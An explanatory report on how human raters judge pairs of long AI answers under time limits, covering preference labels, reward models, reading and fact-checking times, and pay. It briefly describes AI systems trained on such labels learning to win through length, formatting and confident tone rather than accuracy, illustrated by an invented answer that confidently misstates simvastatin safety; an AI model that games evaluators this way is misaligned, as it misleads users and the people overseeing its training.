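# Time limits and surface cues in human judgments of long AI answers

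## What raters are asked to do with two long answers

Companies that build AI chat systems pay people, called raters or annotators, to compare the answers those systems give. A rater sees a prompt (a question or an instruction) and two answers to it, then records which answer they think is better. The recorded choice is a *preference label*. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train their systems and to rank systems against one another.

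AI systems can answer an ordinary question with several hundred words, and those that write research reports produce pages. A rater can skim two such answers and form an opinion in a minute or two, but checking whether their statements are true takes far longer. So the label a rater gives a pair of long answers may reflect a check of the content or only an impression of it, and the data doesn't distinguish the two.

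### One pair from start to finish

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published the complete instructions for one such task in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 people, all with at least a master's degree, to compare research reports written by AI systems. Raters see the query above two reports, which appear side by side in random order and under neutral names to hide which system wrote which. They must pick one, with no option for a tie, and write one to three sentences giving the main reason. At least three raters judge each pair, and the majority decides.

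The instructions also tell raters to read the query and note what it asks for, read each report in full without comparing them, review both against four criteria, and only then choose. Lv and colleagues prescribe this order because raters commonly settle on a favourite after skimming the first few paragraphs. The criteria, in order of priority, are whether the report answers the question in the query, how useful it is, how complete it is and how coherent it is. Accuracy counts as part of usefulness rather than as a separate criterion, since usefulness covers claims backed by evidence and citations that a reader can verify. The researchers had also removed reports with evident factual errors before any rater saw them.

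Other projects ask raters for more than a choice between the two answers. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, say whether the winner is slightly better, better or much better, justify that in 10 to 50 words, and can declare both answers invalid. They are told to leave fact-checking links out of the justification, which suggests that at least some of them look things up. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to which answer won before training.

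In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" labels, because participants repeated the "slightly better" ones too inconsistently.

### How a choice reaches the trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to train an AI system. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes. Developers collect feedback from people, use it to fit a *reward model* that predicts which of two answers raters would prefer, and train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

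In the notation of Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, each training example is a prompt $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label $z$ that equals 1 if the rater preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The reward model gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

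Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the labels as closely as possible.

This formula does not include the rater's reasons. If raters pick the longer answer more often than its content justifies, the best-fitting scores will reward length. Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to look better than the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong.

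*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows how a habit shared by raters can affect training. Suppose two answers would split raters evenly, but in 20% of judgments some common condition raises the chance of choosing the first answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits this exactly gives the first answer a lead of only about 0.12. The last stage of training then multiplies the odds of producing that answer by $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly developers penalise the system for drifting from its starting point. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds more than triple. These figures are illustrative, and no one has measured them in a real labelling operation. The paper is concerned with raters under emotional strain, but the algebra holds for any habit that pushes raters the same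 way. Collecting more labels does not remove this kind of shared error, although it does cancel out random ones.

The same habits affect rankings more directly. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public comparison site run by the French government, where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote. By 7 February 2026 they had cast more than 250,000 votes, which the site's staff turn into a leaderboard with the same Bradley–Terry model. If voters lean towards longer answers, systems that write at length rise in the ranking, even if no system is trained on the votes. Termignon and colleagues call the positions indicative and say that they reflect relative preference.

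### Allowance, time spent and pay

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss raters' working conditions. The *time allowance* is how long an employer allows or tells a rater to spend on one item, and it may be a hard limit or only a target. The *time spent* is how long the rater actually takes. *Pay per item* is a fixed sum for each finished pair, however long it took.

Raters can spend far less time than they are allowed. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged legal documents written by an AI model and were encouraged to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment. The median choice between two documents took 1.92 minutes, about a tenth of the allowance, so the allowance alone is a poor guide to how much scrutiny the documents received. Raising it to 40 minutes would presumably have changed nothing for a lawyer who finished in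 two.

Pay per item gives raters a reason to finish early. At a hypothetical rate of $10 a pair, a rater who spends 20 minutes on each pair earns $30 an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns $300. Casper and colleagues list this incentive to cut corners among the sources of bad feedback. Lv and colleagues pay per pair, but as safeguards they ask raters to spend 10 to 15 minutes on average, flag any pair finished in under three minutes, and limit each rater to 30 pairs a day. Money cannot be the only reason for speed, though. Eleven of the lawyers in the JudgmentBench study worked unpaid through their firms' pro bono programmes, although the published median combines them with the other lawyers.

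Outsiders can rarely examine any of this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually not the time a rater spent on the task.

### Surface cues

A *surface cue* is a feature that a rater can see without checking the content and uses as a sign of quality. The usual ones are length, layout and a confident tone. A heading is a surface cue only when a rater treats it as evidence that the answer is good.

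The same feature can also be a legitimate criterion. If the prompt asks for a table, a rater who rewards one is following instructions. In Lv and colleagues' task, headings, bold text and bullets should not drive the choice by themselves, but they count where they make a report more coherent. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) are stricter. Raters there see the raw formatting marks, such as asterisks, and are told not to let them influence the assessment.

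Carelessness is something else again, and the difference shows up in the arithmetic. Cai and Li, who wanted to filter out chatbot users who click at random, model a person's choice as

$$P(z=1) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of people who would prefer the first answer on a proper look and $\eta$ is attentiveness, from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (full care). Say 70% of careful people prefer the better answer. Raters at half attention choose it 60% of the time, and raters at a tenth choose it 52% of the time. The figure never falls below 50%, so with enough labels the better answer still comes out ahead. A surface cue pulls towards one particular answer. It can carry the better answer below half, and after that every additional label makes the wrong result look more certain.

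Asking raters for their reasons does not settle which of these happened. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the Nvidia series, the researchers told raters to focus on substance and later used a language model to sort their written justifications by topic. Stylistic factors came up in 5.9% of the justifications. The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance worked, and perhaps it did. But raters who know that style should not count have reason to leave it out of their justifications, and they may not have noticed that it influenced them.

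It can still be reasonable to rely on cues such as length, because they are right often enough for a busy person to trust them. In the lawyers' study, the documents that the researchers had designed to be better were also longer, and Yang and colleagues allow that thorough legal work may need more words.

### Two answers about grapefruit juice

In an invented example, a user writes, "I take a statin for my cholesterol. Can I still drink grapefruit juice?" and gets two answers of roughly 500 words each.

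The plain answer is correct and has 450 words in ordinary paragraphs. It explains that grapefruit juice blocks a gut enzyme that breaks down certain statins, so more of the drug reaches the blood. It tells people on simvastatin to avoid the juice, says that pravastatin and rosuvastatin are hardly affected, and suggests asking a pharmacist if unsure.

The polished answer is 550 words long, with headings, a bold summary line, a table of drugs and no hedging. Nearly all of it is correct, but one sentence lists simvastatin among the statins that are safe to take with grapefruit juice. Simvastatin is one of the statins the juice affects most, and too much of the drug in the blood can damage muscle.

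| What the rater wants to know | Plain answer | Polished answer | What finding out takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is it? | 450 words | 550 words | A glance |
| How is it laid out? | Paragraphs | Headings, bold summary, table | A glance |
| How sure does it sound? | "It depends", "ask a pharmacist" | Sure throughout | A few sentences |
| Is it on the topic? | Yes | Yes | A few sentences |
| Do the answers contradict each other? | Yes, on simvastatin | Yes, on simvastatin | An attentive read of both |
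| Who is right about simvastatin? | Correct | Wrong | A search, or prior knowledge |
| Is the rest true? | Yes | Yes | A search for each claim |

A rater can check the first four rows in thirty seconds. The polished answer wins or draws on those rows, but none of them bears on the error. A rater who reads both answers attentively has an advantage over someone who reads only one, because they can notice that the answers disagree about simvastatin. They can then check the drug's patient leaflet to see which answer is right. A rater who notices the conflict but doesn't search has to guess, and the confident tone is the closest thing to a clue.

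The step in the last row takes the most time. A *checkable claim* is a statement in an answer that can turn out to be true or false, and an answer's *checking time* is the time it takes to verify all its checkable claims, not counting the time to read it. False claims aren't marked, so a rater who wants to be sure has to check the true ones as well.

### The claim about time

Time pressure is a plausible explanation for raters' reliance on surface cues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists it among the conditions under which people make preference judgments, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Casper and colleagues list limited time, along with limited attention and care, as a cause of simple mistakes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the speed of the lawyers in their study may partly reflect rules of thumb such as favouring the longer document.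 If short time limits push raters from checking answers to relying on surface cues, longer limits would lead them to check more.

None of these three works tested whether changing the time limit changes raters' choices, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. The lawyers used only a tenth of their 20 minutes. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Raters may skip checking because nobody rewards them for it, or check and miss errors because they lack the knowledge, and more time would fix neither problem. If time limits do matter, raters given two minutes for the grapefruit pair should choose the polished answer more often than raters given twenty, and the difference should come from people who used the extra time to look up simvastatin.

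## How long it takes to read and check a long answer

The two grapefruit answers come to 1,000 words between them. A rater who wants to be sure which is better has to read those words and then check the claims in them, and a simple formula gives the time for both jobs:

$$T = \frac{W}{r} + n \times c$$

Here $W$ is the number of words in both answers, $r$ is the rater's reading speed in words per minute, $n$ is the number of checkable claims and $c$ is the average minutes per check. The first term is the reading time and the second is the checking time.

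A rater with a time allowance of $A$ minutes has $A - W/r$ minutes left after reading. The share of claims they can check is

$$s = \frac{A - W/r}{n \times c}$$

The share is always between 0 and 1, and it is 0 for a rater who runs out of time while still reading.

### The grapefruit pair in numbers

Suppose the rater reads 240 words a minute, the pair contains 50 checkable claims and each check takes one minute. Reading then takes about 4 minutes and checking takes 50, so a full check takes about 54 minutes. The assumed figures are illustrative, and measured ones follow.

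A rater given 15 minutes has 10.8 minutes left for checks after reading, enough to verify about 22% of the claims. Three minutes isn't enough time to finish reading the answer.

| Allowance | Share checked, 1,000 words and 50 claims | Share checked, 500 words and 25 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0% | 4% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 12% |
| 15 minutes | 22% | 52% |
| 30 minutes | 52% | 100% |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 100% |

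Halving the length of both answers more than doubles the share of claims a rater can check in 15 minutes, because the shorter answers take less time to read and contain fewer claims. Doubling the time limit to 30 minutes would raise the share by exactly the same amount.

If one of the 50 claims is false and the rater picks claims to check at random, $s$ is also the chance of catching the error. With 15 minutes, the rater would miss the simvastatin mistake nearly four times in five. If two claims were false, the rater would have about a 39% chance of catching at least one.

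### Reading speed

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would take 3.3 to 5.7 minutes to read the grapefruit pair. People who read English as a second language are slower on average.

This range matters little for the total, since two or three minutes is small next to 50 minutes of checking, but it matters much more when the time limit is short. Even the reader at 300 words a minute can't finish both answers in three minutes, and at five minutes the slower reader is still reading while the faster one has started checking.

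Raters who get through a text faster than this, for example by finishing 1,000 words in one minute, are scanning it. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have several distinct speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it.

### Counting claims and timing checks

The value of $n$ depends on what counts as one claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used very small units. It split short biographies written by three AI systems into "atomic facts", statements that each contain a single piece of information. One sentence listing three television programmes in which a woman had appeared became eight facts, including, for each programme, the fact that it was a television show. The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words and 26 to 41 facts, or roughly one fact for every four words. At that density the grapefruit pair would contain well over 200 claims.

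Biographies contain an unusual amount of checkable detail, which is partly why Min and colleagues chose them. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found a lower count in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, where they extracted claims from 170 AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The answers had 11.3 claims on average, and the longest list had 24. About 9% of the claims were opinions or remarks about wording, so they could not be true or false. VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method, leaves these out by extracting only claims that it can verify. In the grapefruit pair, the advice to ask a pharmacist wouldn't count towards $n$.

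Estimates of $c$ vary even more. The quickest checks were in *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), where annotators checked roughly 350 claims an hour, or about ten seconds each. The conditions were very favourable, because each answer was about a sentence long, a program had already split it into fragments at punctuation and small words such as "the", and the annotators had the Wikipedia page that contained the correct answer.

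Min and colleagues hired freelancers with fact-checking experience at $15 to $25 an hour and spent $4 per biography. If all of that went on wages, checking took between 10 and 16 minutes per biography, or 17 to 28 seconds per fact. Niwa and colleagues' three professional annotators each needed about three minutes per claim, 294 hours in total. They were given up to ten web pages to consult for each claim.

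The slowest of these checks takes about eighteen times as long as the quickest, but much of that gap comes from differences in the size of the pieces being checked. Cutting an answer into more claims makes each one quicker to check, so $c$ tends to fall as $n$ rises. The formula uses their product, which varies less than either one.

| Study | Material | Time per claim | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
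| Dentan and colleagues | One-sentence answers, correct page supplied | 10 seconds | Just under an hour per 1,000 words |
| Min and colleagues | Short biographies, checked against Wikipedia | 17–28 seconds | 70–115 minutes per 1,000 words |
| Niwa and colleagues | Answers to contested questions, up to ten pages supplied | 3 minutes | About 70 minutes for two answers |
| Grapefruit pair | Illustrative | 1 minute | 50 minutes |

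The last column is calculated from the studies' published figures. The first row, for instance, scales up from very short texts and assumes six characters to a word. None of the three studies timed a rater comparing two long answers, so the agreement between them may be partly luck. Still, they suggest that the 50-minute estimate for the grapefruit pair is a little low. Based on the measured times per 1,000 words, a rater could check between 9% and 19% of the claims in 15 minutes. Annotators in all three studies were also told where to look, so a rater who has to find a trustworthy source first would need longer.

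The time spent checking also costs money. Niwa and colleagues put the cost at about $7.50 per claim, which would come to $375 for the 50 claims in the grapefruit pair. At Min and colleagues' $4 per biography, checking 1,000 words would cost about $29. Even the lower figure, $29, is nearly three times the hypothetical $10 per pair used earlier to illustrate piece rates.

Checking long answers takes so much time that researchers have built tools to automate it, several of which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) has a language model split an answer into individual facts, search the web for each one and judge whether the results support it. VeriFastScore saves time by extracting and verifying all the claims in roughly one pass of a model. People still need to check the automatic verdicts, especially on claims marked as unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods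 Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an audit in which people agreed with 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. For a rater who relied on the tool to find errors, about a third of the flagged claims would be false alarms.

### Why some claims take longer to check

Two answers with the same length and number of claims can take very different amounts of time to read and check. The difference comes from $c$, which is an average over claims that may have little in common.

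Checking a date usually takes one search. A drug dose can take several, because the right figure may depend on the patient's age, weight and kidney function and on the form of the drug. A rater can't look up a new mathematical proof and has to follow every step, since one wrong step can invalidate it. A computer program is quick to run, but a successful run shows only that it works on the inputs the rater tried.

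A few hard claims can take up most of the checking time. If five of the 50 claims in the grapefruit pair took ten minutes each to check instead of one, the total would rise from 50 to 95 minutes with no change in the length of the answers. The share a rater could check in 15 minutes would fall from 22% to 11%.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, separates numeric claims from descriptive ones. A checker can settle a numeric claim, such as a company's earnings per share for a particular period, by comparing one or more values. Descriptive claims, such as those about a policy change, a company's legal compliance or its dependence on a supplier, often have no single number to compare. They are probably slower to check on the whole, although finding a figure in a long filing can take a while too.

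False claims can take a long time to detect. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity AI, a search-based system, and found that in 13 cases a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In another seven, the checker had to read a whole page and notice something was missing. One biography credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, and the only evidence against it was that neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other.

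Annotators can spend time checking a claim without reaching a verdict. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had an average of 9.4 pages for each claim and still could not settle 29% of the claims either way. They cited 667 pages as evidence, out of 10,011 distinct pages collected for the project. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so an annotator had to establish what was true on a particular date.

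The time needed to check a claim depends as much on the rater as on the claim. A pharmacist could answer the simvastatin question from memory in seconds, but a rater who can't follow the mathematics in a proof couldn't check it however much time they had.

### Judging content takes longer than judging presentation

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the time people spend on the content of answers with the time they spend on presentation. Its 32 raters had at least an undergraduate degree in a climate-related field. They judged answers from seven AI systems to 300 questions, with three raters per answer. Most answers were three to five sentences long.

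In a screening step, raters read the question and answer and confirmed that they understood them. They then rated the answer's presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) on a five-point scale. After that, they rated its content for accuracy, specificity, completeness, and whether it conveyed scientific uncertainty properly.

The content ratings generally took longer than the presentation ratings, even though the presentation ratings came first. For most systems, the screening step also took longer than all four presentation ratings together. So once someone has read a short answer, judging how well it is written takes less time than the reading did.

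Raters also gave high ratings faster than low ones, partly because they had to say what was wrong when they chose either of the two lowest scores. But the same pattern held among scores of 3, 4 and 5, which required no explanation. A rater in a hurry could therefore save time by approving an answer. Bulian and colleagues' data can't show whether raters did this, since weak answers may take longer to think about.

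These times are much too short to measure a full check. Bulian and colleagues let raters look something up briefly but told them to choose "I don't know" rather than do research. They also gave raters an AI-written critique of each answer, with quotations from Wikipedia for the content questions. Nearly all the individual judgments took less than a minute, and accuracy was the quickest of the four content ratings. Min and colleagues' fact-checkers apparently needed 10 to 16 minutes for biographies only somewhat longer than these answers. The climate raters were probably judging whether an answer seemed accurate from the critique and what they already knew, though this still took longer than judging its style.

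### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats each claim as a separate check, but claims about the same subject often share a source. For example, a single leaflet might be enough to check four statements about pravastatin. *EAVer* (2026) describes an automatic checker that groups an answer's claims by subject and runs one search per group, skipping the search when it is already confident about every claim in the group. Across 1,447 answers, it made 19,334 decisions about claims, around 13 per answer, and ran far fewer searches than it made decisions.

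Grouping claims by source can save a lot of time. Suppose that finding a source takes three minutes and comparing one claim with an open source takes 15 seconds. If each of the 50 grapefruit claims needed its own source, checking them would take more than two and a half hours. If they fell into 12 groups that each shared a source, it would take about 49 minutes. Two answers to the same prompt should overlap a good deal, so raters who compare pairs can also save time this way. Min and colleagues gave each fact-checker three biographies of the same person at once for this reason.

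Some claims also depend on others. In the example of the television programmes, the checker found no support for two of the three appearances, so it no longer mattered whether those two were television shows.

The chance of catching an error equals $s$ only when raters choose claims at random, and few people would. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were more often wrong for all three systems, so someone who starts at the top and stops when time runs out will do worse than the formula predicts. Starting with the claims that answer the question directly is a better plan. In Niwa and colleagues' data, these made up only a quarter of all claims and 70 of the 250 that annotators found to be false, so a rater who checked only those would miss most of the errors, though presumably the less serious ones.

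A rater who has noticed the disagreement over simvastatin can settle it about five minutes after starting to read, so the 22% chance applies to a rater who doesn't know where to look. Comparing the answers helps only when both cover the same point, and two AI systems can make the same mistake.

A rater who finds an error can also stop early. If one of 50 claims is false and the rater checks them in random order, finding it takes 25 or 26 checks on average, and stopping then cuts the total from 54 minutes to about 30. That may be reasonable if the error is as dangerous as the one about simvastatin. A rater who finds no error has to check all 50 claims to rule one out. And finding a mistake in one answer doesn't show that the other has no worse ones.

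People also make mistakes when they check. When two of Min and colleagues' freelancers labelled the same biographies, they agreed on between 88% and 96% of the facts, depending on which system wrote the biographies. Some disagreements were matters of interpretation, but others were errors, such as overlooking a fact in a table. People are therefore somewhat less likely to catch a false claim than to check it.

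Finally, a rater can start checking before reading both answers in full. The formula gives a share of zero for three minutes, but in that time a rater could scan both answers for the drug names, spot the contradiction and look it up. With a longer allowance, $s$ is how much a rater could check by using all of it, and the lawyers who took two minutes of their 20 were far below that limit.

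## How much time raters get and how much they use

A rater with 15 minutes for the grapefruit pair could check about a fifth of its claims, so the time raters get matters. Research teams sometimes publish the instructions they gave their raters. For commercial work, most public numbers on rating time come from raters who talked to journalists, as Google's contract raters have done more than once.

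### Deadlines for Google's contract raters

Google hires thousands of raters through outside firms such as Hitachi's GlobalLogic. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian article of September 2025 in which ten of these raters complained of increasingly tight deadlines. One woman, who joined GlobalLogic in early 2024, at first had 30 minutes for each task, but about six months later she had only 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

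If her tasks had two answers, together they were as long as the grapefruit pair. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes under either time limit, so halving the limit cut the time for checking by 58%, from about 26 minutes to 11. By the earlier estimate for that pair, she could have checked 52% of the claims before the change and 22% after it.

Briefly's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* reports that another rater, the technical writer Rachael Sawyer, had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each. Her job was different because she reviewed summaries and short films made by Google's AI system, Gemini, and flagged violent or sexual material, which a person can usually recognise without looking anything up.

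The shortest deadlines come from an earlier Bloomberg investigation of the people who rated Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, quoted a contractor who called the workforce scared, stressed and underpaid. OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* reprints the passage on deadlines. According to internal documents, raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, on subjects from medication doses to state laws in which they had no special expertise. A typical adult needs a little over two minutes to read a 500-word answer, so a three-minute limit leaves less than a minute to check it.

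Google does not seem to have expected raters to check much in the time they had. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes guidelines that told raters, for some tasks, to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. The guidelines also included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked raters to judge Bard's advice on the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater who followed these instructions would have skipped most checks even with half an hour, so the three-minute deadline can't be the only reason errors got through.

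Longer deadlines also cost more. Contractors on the Bard work could earn as little as $14 an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Bot Trained by 'Scared, Stressed, Underpaid' Workers* (2023). At that wage, three minutes of a rater's time costs 70 cents, and the 54 minutes needed to fully check the grapefruit pair would cost $12.60.

All the Google figures come from workers' accounts and leaked documents. The report of 30-minute and 15-minute timers comes from one person, and so does the report of a ten-minute limit. Raters with comfortable deadlines had less reason to talk to a reporter, so most of Google's raters may get more time than these figures suggest.

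### The allowances side by side

The table compares these deadlines with the two research protocols described earlier. The last column shows how many words a typical adult could read in that time at Brysbaert's 238 words a minute, if they did nothing else.

| Raters | Material | Time allowance | Words readable in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 annotators with master's degrees (Lv and colleagues) | Two full research reports written by AI systems | 10–15 minutes on average | 2,380–3,570 |
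| 51 practising lawyers (Yang and colleagues) | Legal documents written by an AI model | Up to 20 minutes | 4,760 |
| Google contract rater, early 2024 | AI answers of about 500 words each | 30 minutes | 7,140 |
| The same rater, about six months later | AI answers of about 500 words each | 15 minutes | 3,570 |
| Google contract rater, from spring 2024 | Summaries and short films made by Gemini | 10 minutes | 2,380 |
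| Google contract raters, 2023 | Chatbot answers on subjects from drug doses to state laws | As little as 3 minutes | 714 |

The 15 minutes in the first row may not be enough, because Lv and colleagues ask raters to read both reports in full. If each report has 1,800 words, reading alone takes all 15 minutes, and the rater still has to review four criteria and write a justification. Raters who aim for ten minutes spend all of it reading if each report has about 1,200 words.

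Their check for rushing, which flags anyone who takes less than three minutes, has a similar weakness because it ignores length. Someone who spends four minutes on two 3,000-word reports passes, although a typical reader would have read less than a sixth of the text in that time.

Both research protocols therefore allowed the same amount of time for every pair. Google's shortest deadline in 2023 was three minutes, so its deadlines evidently differed between tasks. Google may have set them in bands, with more time for some types of task or for longer answers, but the differences could also just reflect different managers on different projects. None of the allowances in the table is a rate, such as a number of minutes per thousand words.

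A flat allowance squeezes checking harder as answers get longer. Take 15 minutes and the grapefruit pair's assumptions (one claim for every 20 words, one minute per check):

| Words in both answers | Minutes left after reading | Claims | Share the rater can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.9 | 25 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 50 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 6.6 | 100 | 7% |
| 3,600 | 0 | 180 | 0% |

When the text grows from 500 words to 2,000, the share falls to about an eighth. A time allowance proportional to length would keep the share constant.

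### Time spent on a pair of stories

A time allowance sets only the maximum, and raters may use far less, as the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes shows. That is long enough to read about 460 words. Logged times from other projects give a better idea of how long people spend when they have two texts in front of them.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories, each 400 to 600 words long. For every pair they made six choices, one overall and one for each of five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and they could not declare a tie. They worked on their own over seven days while the software logged their times.

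The median was 5.2 minutes per pair. Two stories of 450 words take about 3.8 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, which leaves about 85 seconds for six choices, or 14 seconds each. Stories contain nothing to look up, so 5.2 minutes is roughly how long it takes to read and judge two texts of this size without fact-checking. A rater who spends five minutes on the slightly longer grapefruit pair has probably read both answers and checked almost nothing.

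The slowest student spent a median of 418 seconds per pair, and the fastest spent 108. Reading 900 words in 108 seconds requires a speed of 500 words a minute and leaves no time to make the six choices. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute.

The researchers noticed this and kept the fast student's choices anyway. The student was an English major and professional reader, worked at a steady pace throughout, and influenced the overall result no more than several slower students did, so one quick reader didn't drive the findings. These checks can't show whether the student read the stories properly. Comparing the student's choices with the others' wouldn't show it either, because the students agreed with one another on only 53.8% of choices, when coin tosses would have given 50%.

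Every student received $100. A student at the group's median pace would have earned about $19 an hour, and the fastest, who averaged 131 seconds a pair, about $46. The fixed payment rewarded speed as pay per item does, though possibly no student rushed for the money.

### Reading a fast choice as a strong preference

Some researchers want to use the time raters spend on a choice as training data, because a preference label does not distinguish a clear win from a near tie. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Software can record decision times automatically, while asking raters how strongly they feel takes extra work. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on the tendency to decide faster when the difference is large.

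In one of their simulations, the average time for a choice depends on the gap $\Delta u$ between the true values of the two options:

$$t = \frac{10}{|\Delta u| + 1}$$

Comparing two equally good options takes 10 units of time. This falls to 5 units when the gap in quality is 1, and to 2 units when the gap is 4.

ResponseRank runs this reasoning backwards, from time to strength. It takes a small group of comparisons and ranks them from fastest to slowest. The reward model then has to give the winning answer a bigger lead in the fast comparisons than in the slow ones. For a group of two, with $s_1$ as the winner's lead in the faster comparison and $s_2$ as its lead in the slower one, the model assigns the observed ranking the probability

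$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make $P$ as large as possible. The 1 in each denominator stands for a dummy entry with a lead of zero, placed last in the ranking. This entry pushes both leads above zero, because the rater preferred those answers. If a group holds a single comparison, only the last fraction remains, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

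If the model gives the winner a lead of 1.7 in the fast comparison and 0.5 in the slow one, $P$ is 42%. If the leads are swapped, $P$ drops to 17%, so training pushes the model towards giving the larger lead in the fast comparison.

The method uses only the order of the times within a group. Some people are slow at everything, so Kaufmann and colleagues compared each rater's times only with that rater's other times. They also sorted the comparisons into eight length bands and compared times only within a band, because long answers take longer to read. If a rater takes four minutes over two 500-word answers and one minute over two 100-word answers, the difference may come entirely from reading time rather than from how close the choice was. Without the bands, the method would treat preferences between long answers as weak just because the answers are long.

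In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers with four labels per pair from a pool of 227 raters, raters spent more time on longer texts. The median correlation between time and length across raters was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is a substantial link, but it doesn't show how much longer the raters took. A rater who spends one extra second on every additional hundred words can produce a high correlation while reading hardly any of those words.

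Response time was nearly useless as a measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four raters as a stand-in for how clear the preference was. This agreement's correlation with time was only −0.08 within raters, and −0.05 after also sorting by length. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, a model trained on response times scored 47.2%, about the same as one trained on random rankings (47.7%) and below one trained without strength information (52.6%). A model trained on rankings based on rater agreement scored 55.6%, so the method can work when the measure of strength is good.

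The researchers offer two explanations. One is that MultiPref raters also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and write justifications, all of which is included in the recorded time. The other is that raters skim or skip parts of long texts. Changing the number of length bands, from none to 32, made very little difference to the results, which led Kaufmann and colleagues to question whether longer texts necessarily take more time to evaluate. Their data aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

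Skimming would be a serious problem for any method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences. Suppose a rater picks the polished grapefruit answer after 40 seconds, then spends five minutes on another pair of the same length because they stop to look up a dose. ResponseRank would treat the 40-second choice as the stronger preference, and the reward model would learn more from the headings and the bold summary than from the dose check. When Kaufmann and colleagues left out all grouping, ResponseRank did worse than random rankings on one test. They raise the possibility that consistently fast raters may produce poor labels, which the method then counts as strong.

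### Judging search results

Search engine researchers have measured more directly how time depends on length, by paying people to judge relevance, meaning whether a document answers a given query. *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Balayn and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies. Smucker and colleagues found that judges took about 10 seconds for a 100-word document and about 25 seconds for a 1,000-word one. Two other studies, one of them on posts to the Usenet discussion network, found no significant link between time and length.

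A judge who spends 25 seconds on a 1,000-word document would have to read 2,400 words a minute to read all of it. Even a 100-word document read in 10 seconds requires 600 words a minute. These judges were scanning for the part that answered the query.

In an experiment by Roy and colleagues, 49 people each judged 40 passages. Half saw the passages on a screen and half heard a recording. Nobody had a time limit, though the on-screen group had to wait five seconds before they could answer.

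| Average passage length | Time on screen | Time with audio |
|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 14.1 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| 42 words | 15.3 seconds | 25.5 seconds |
| 63 words | 15.2 seconds | 28.5 seconds |
| 100 words | 21.4 seconds | 31.0 seconds |
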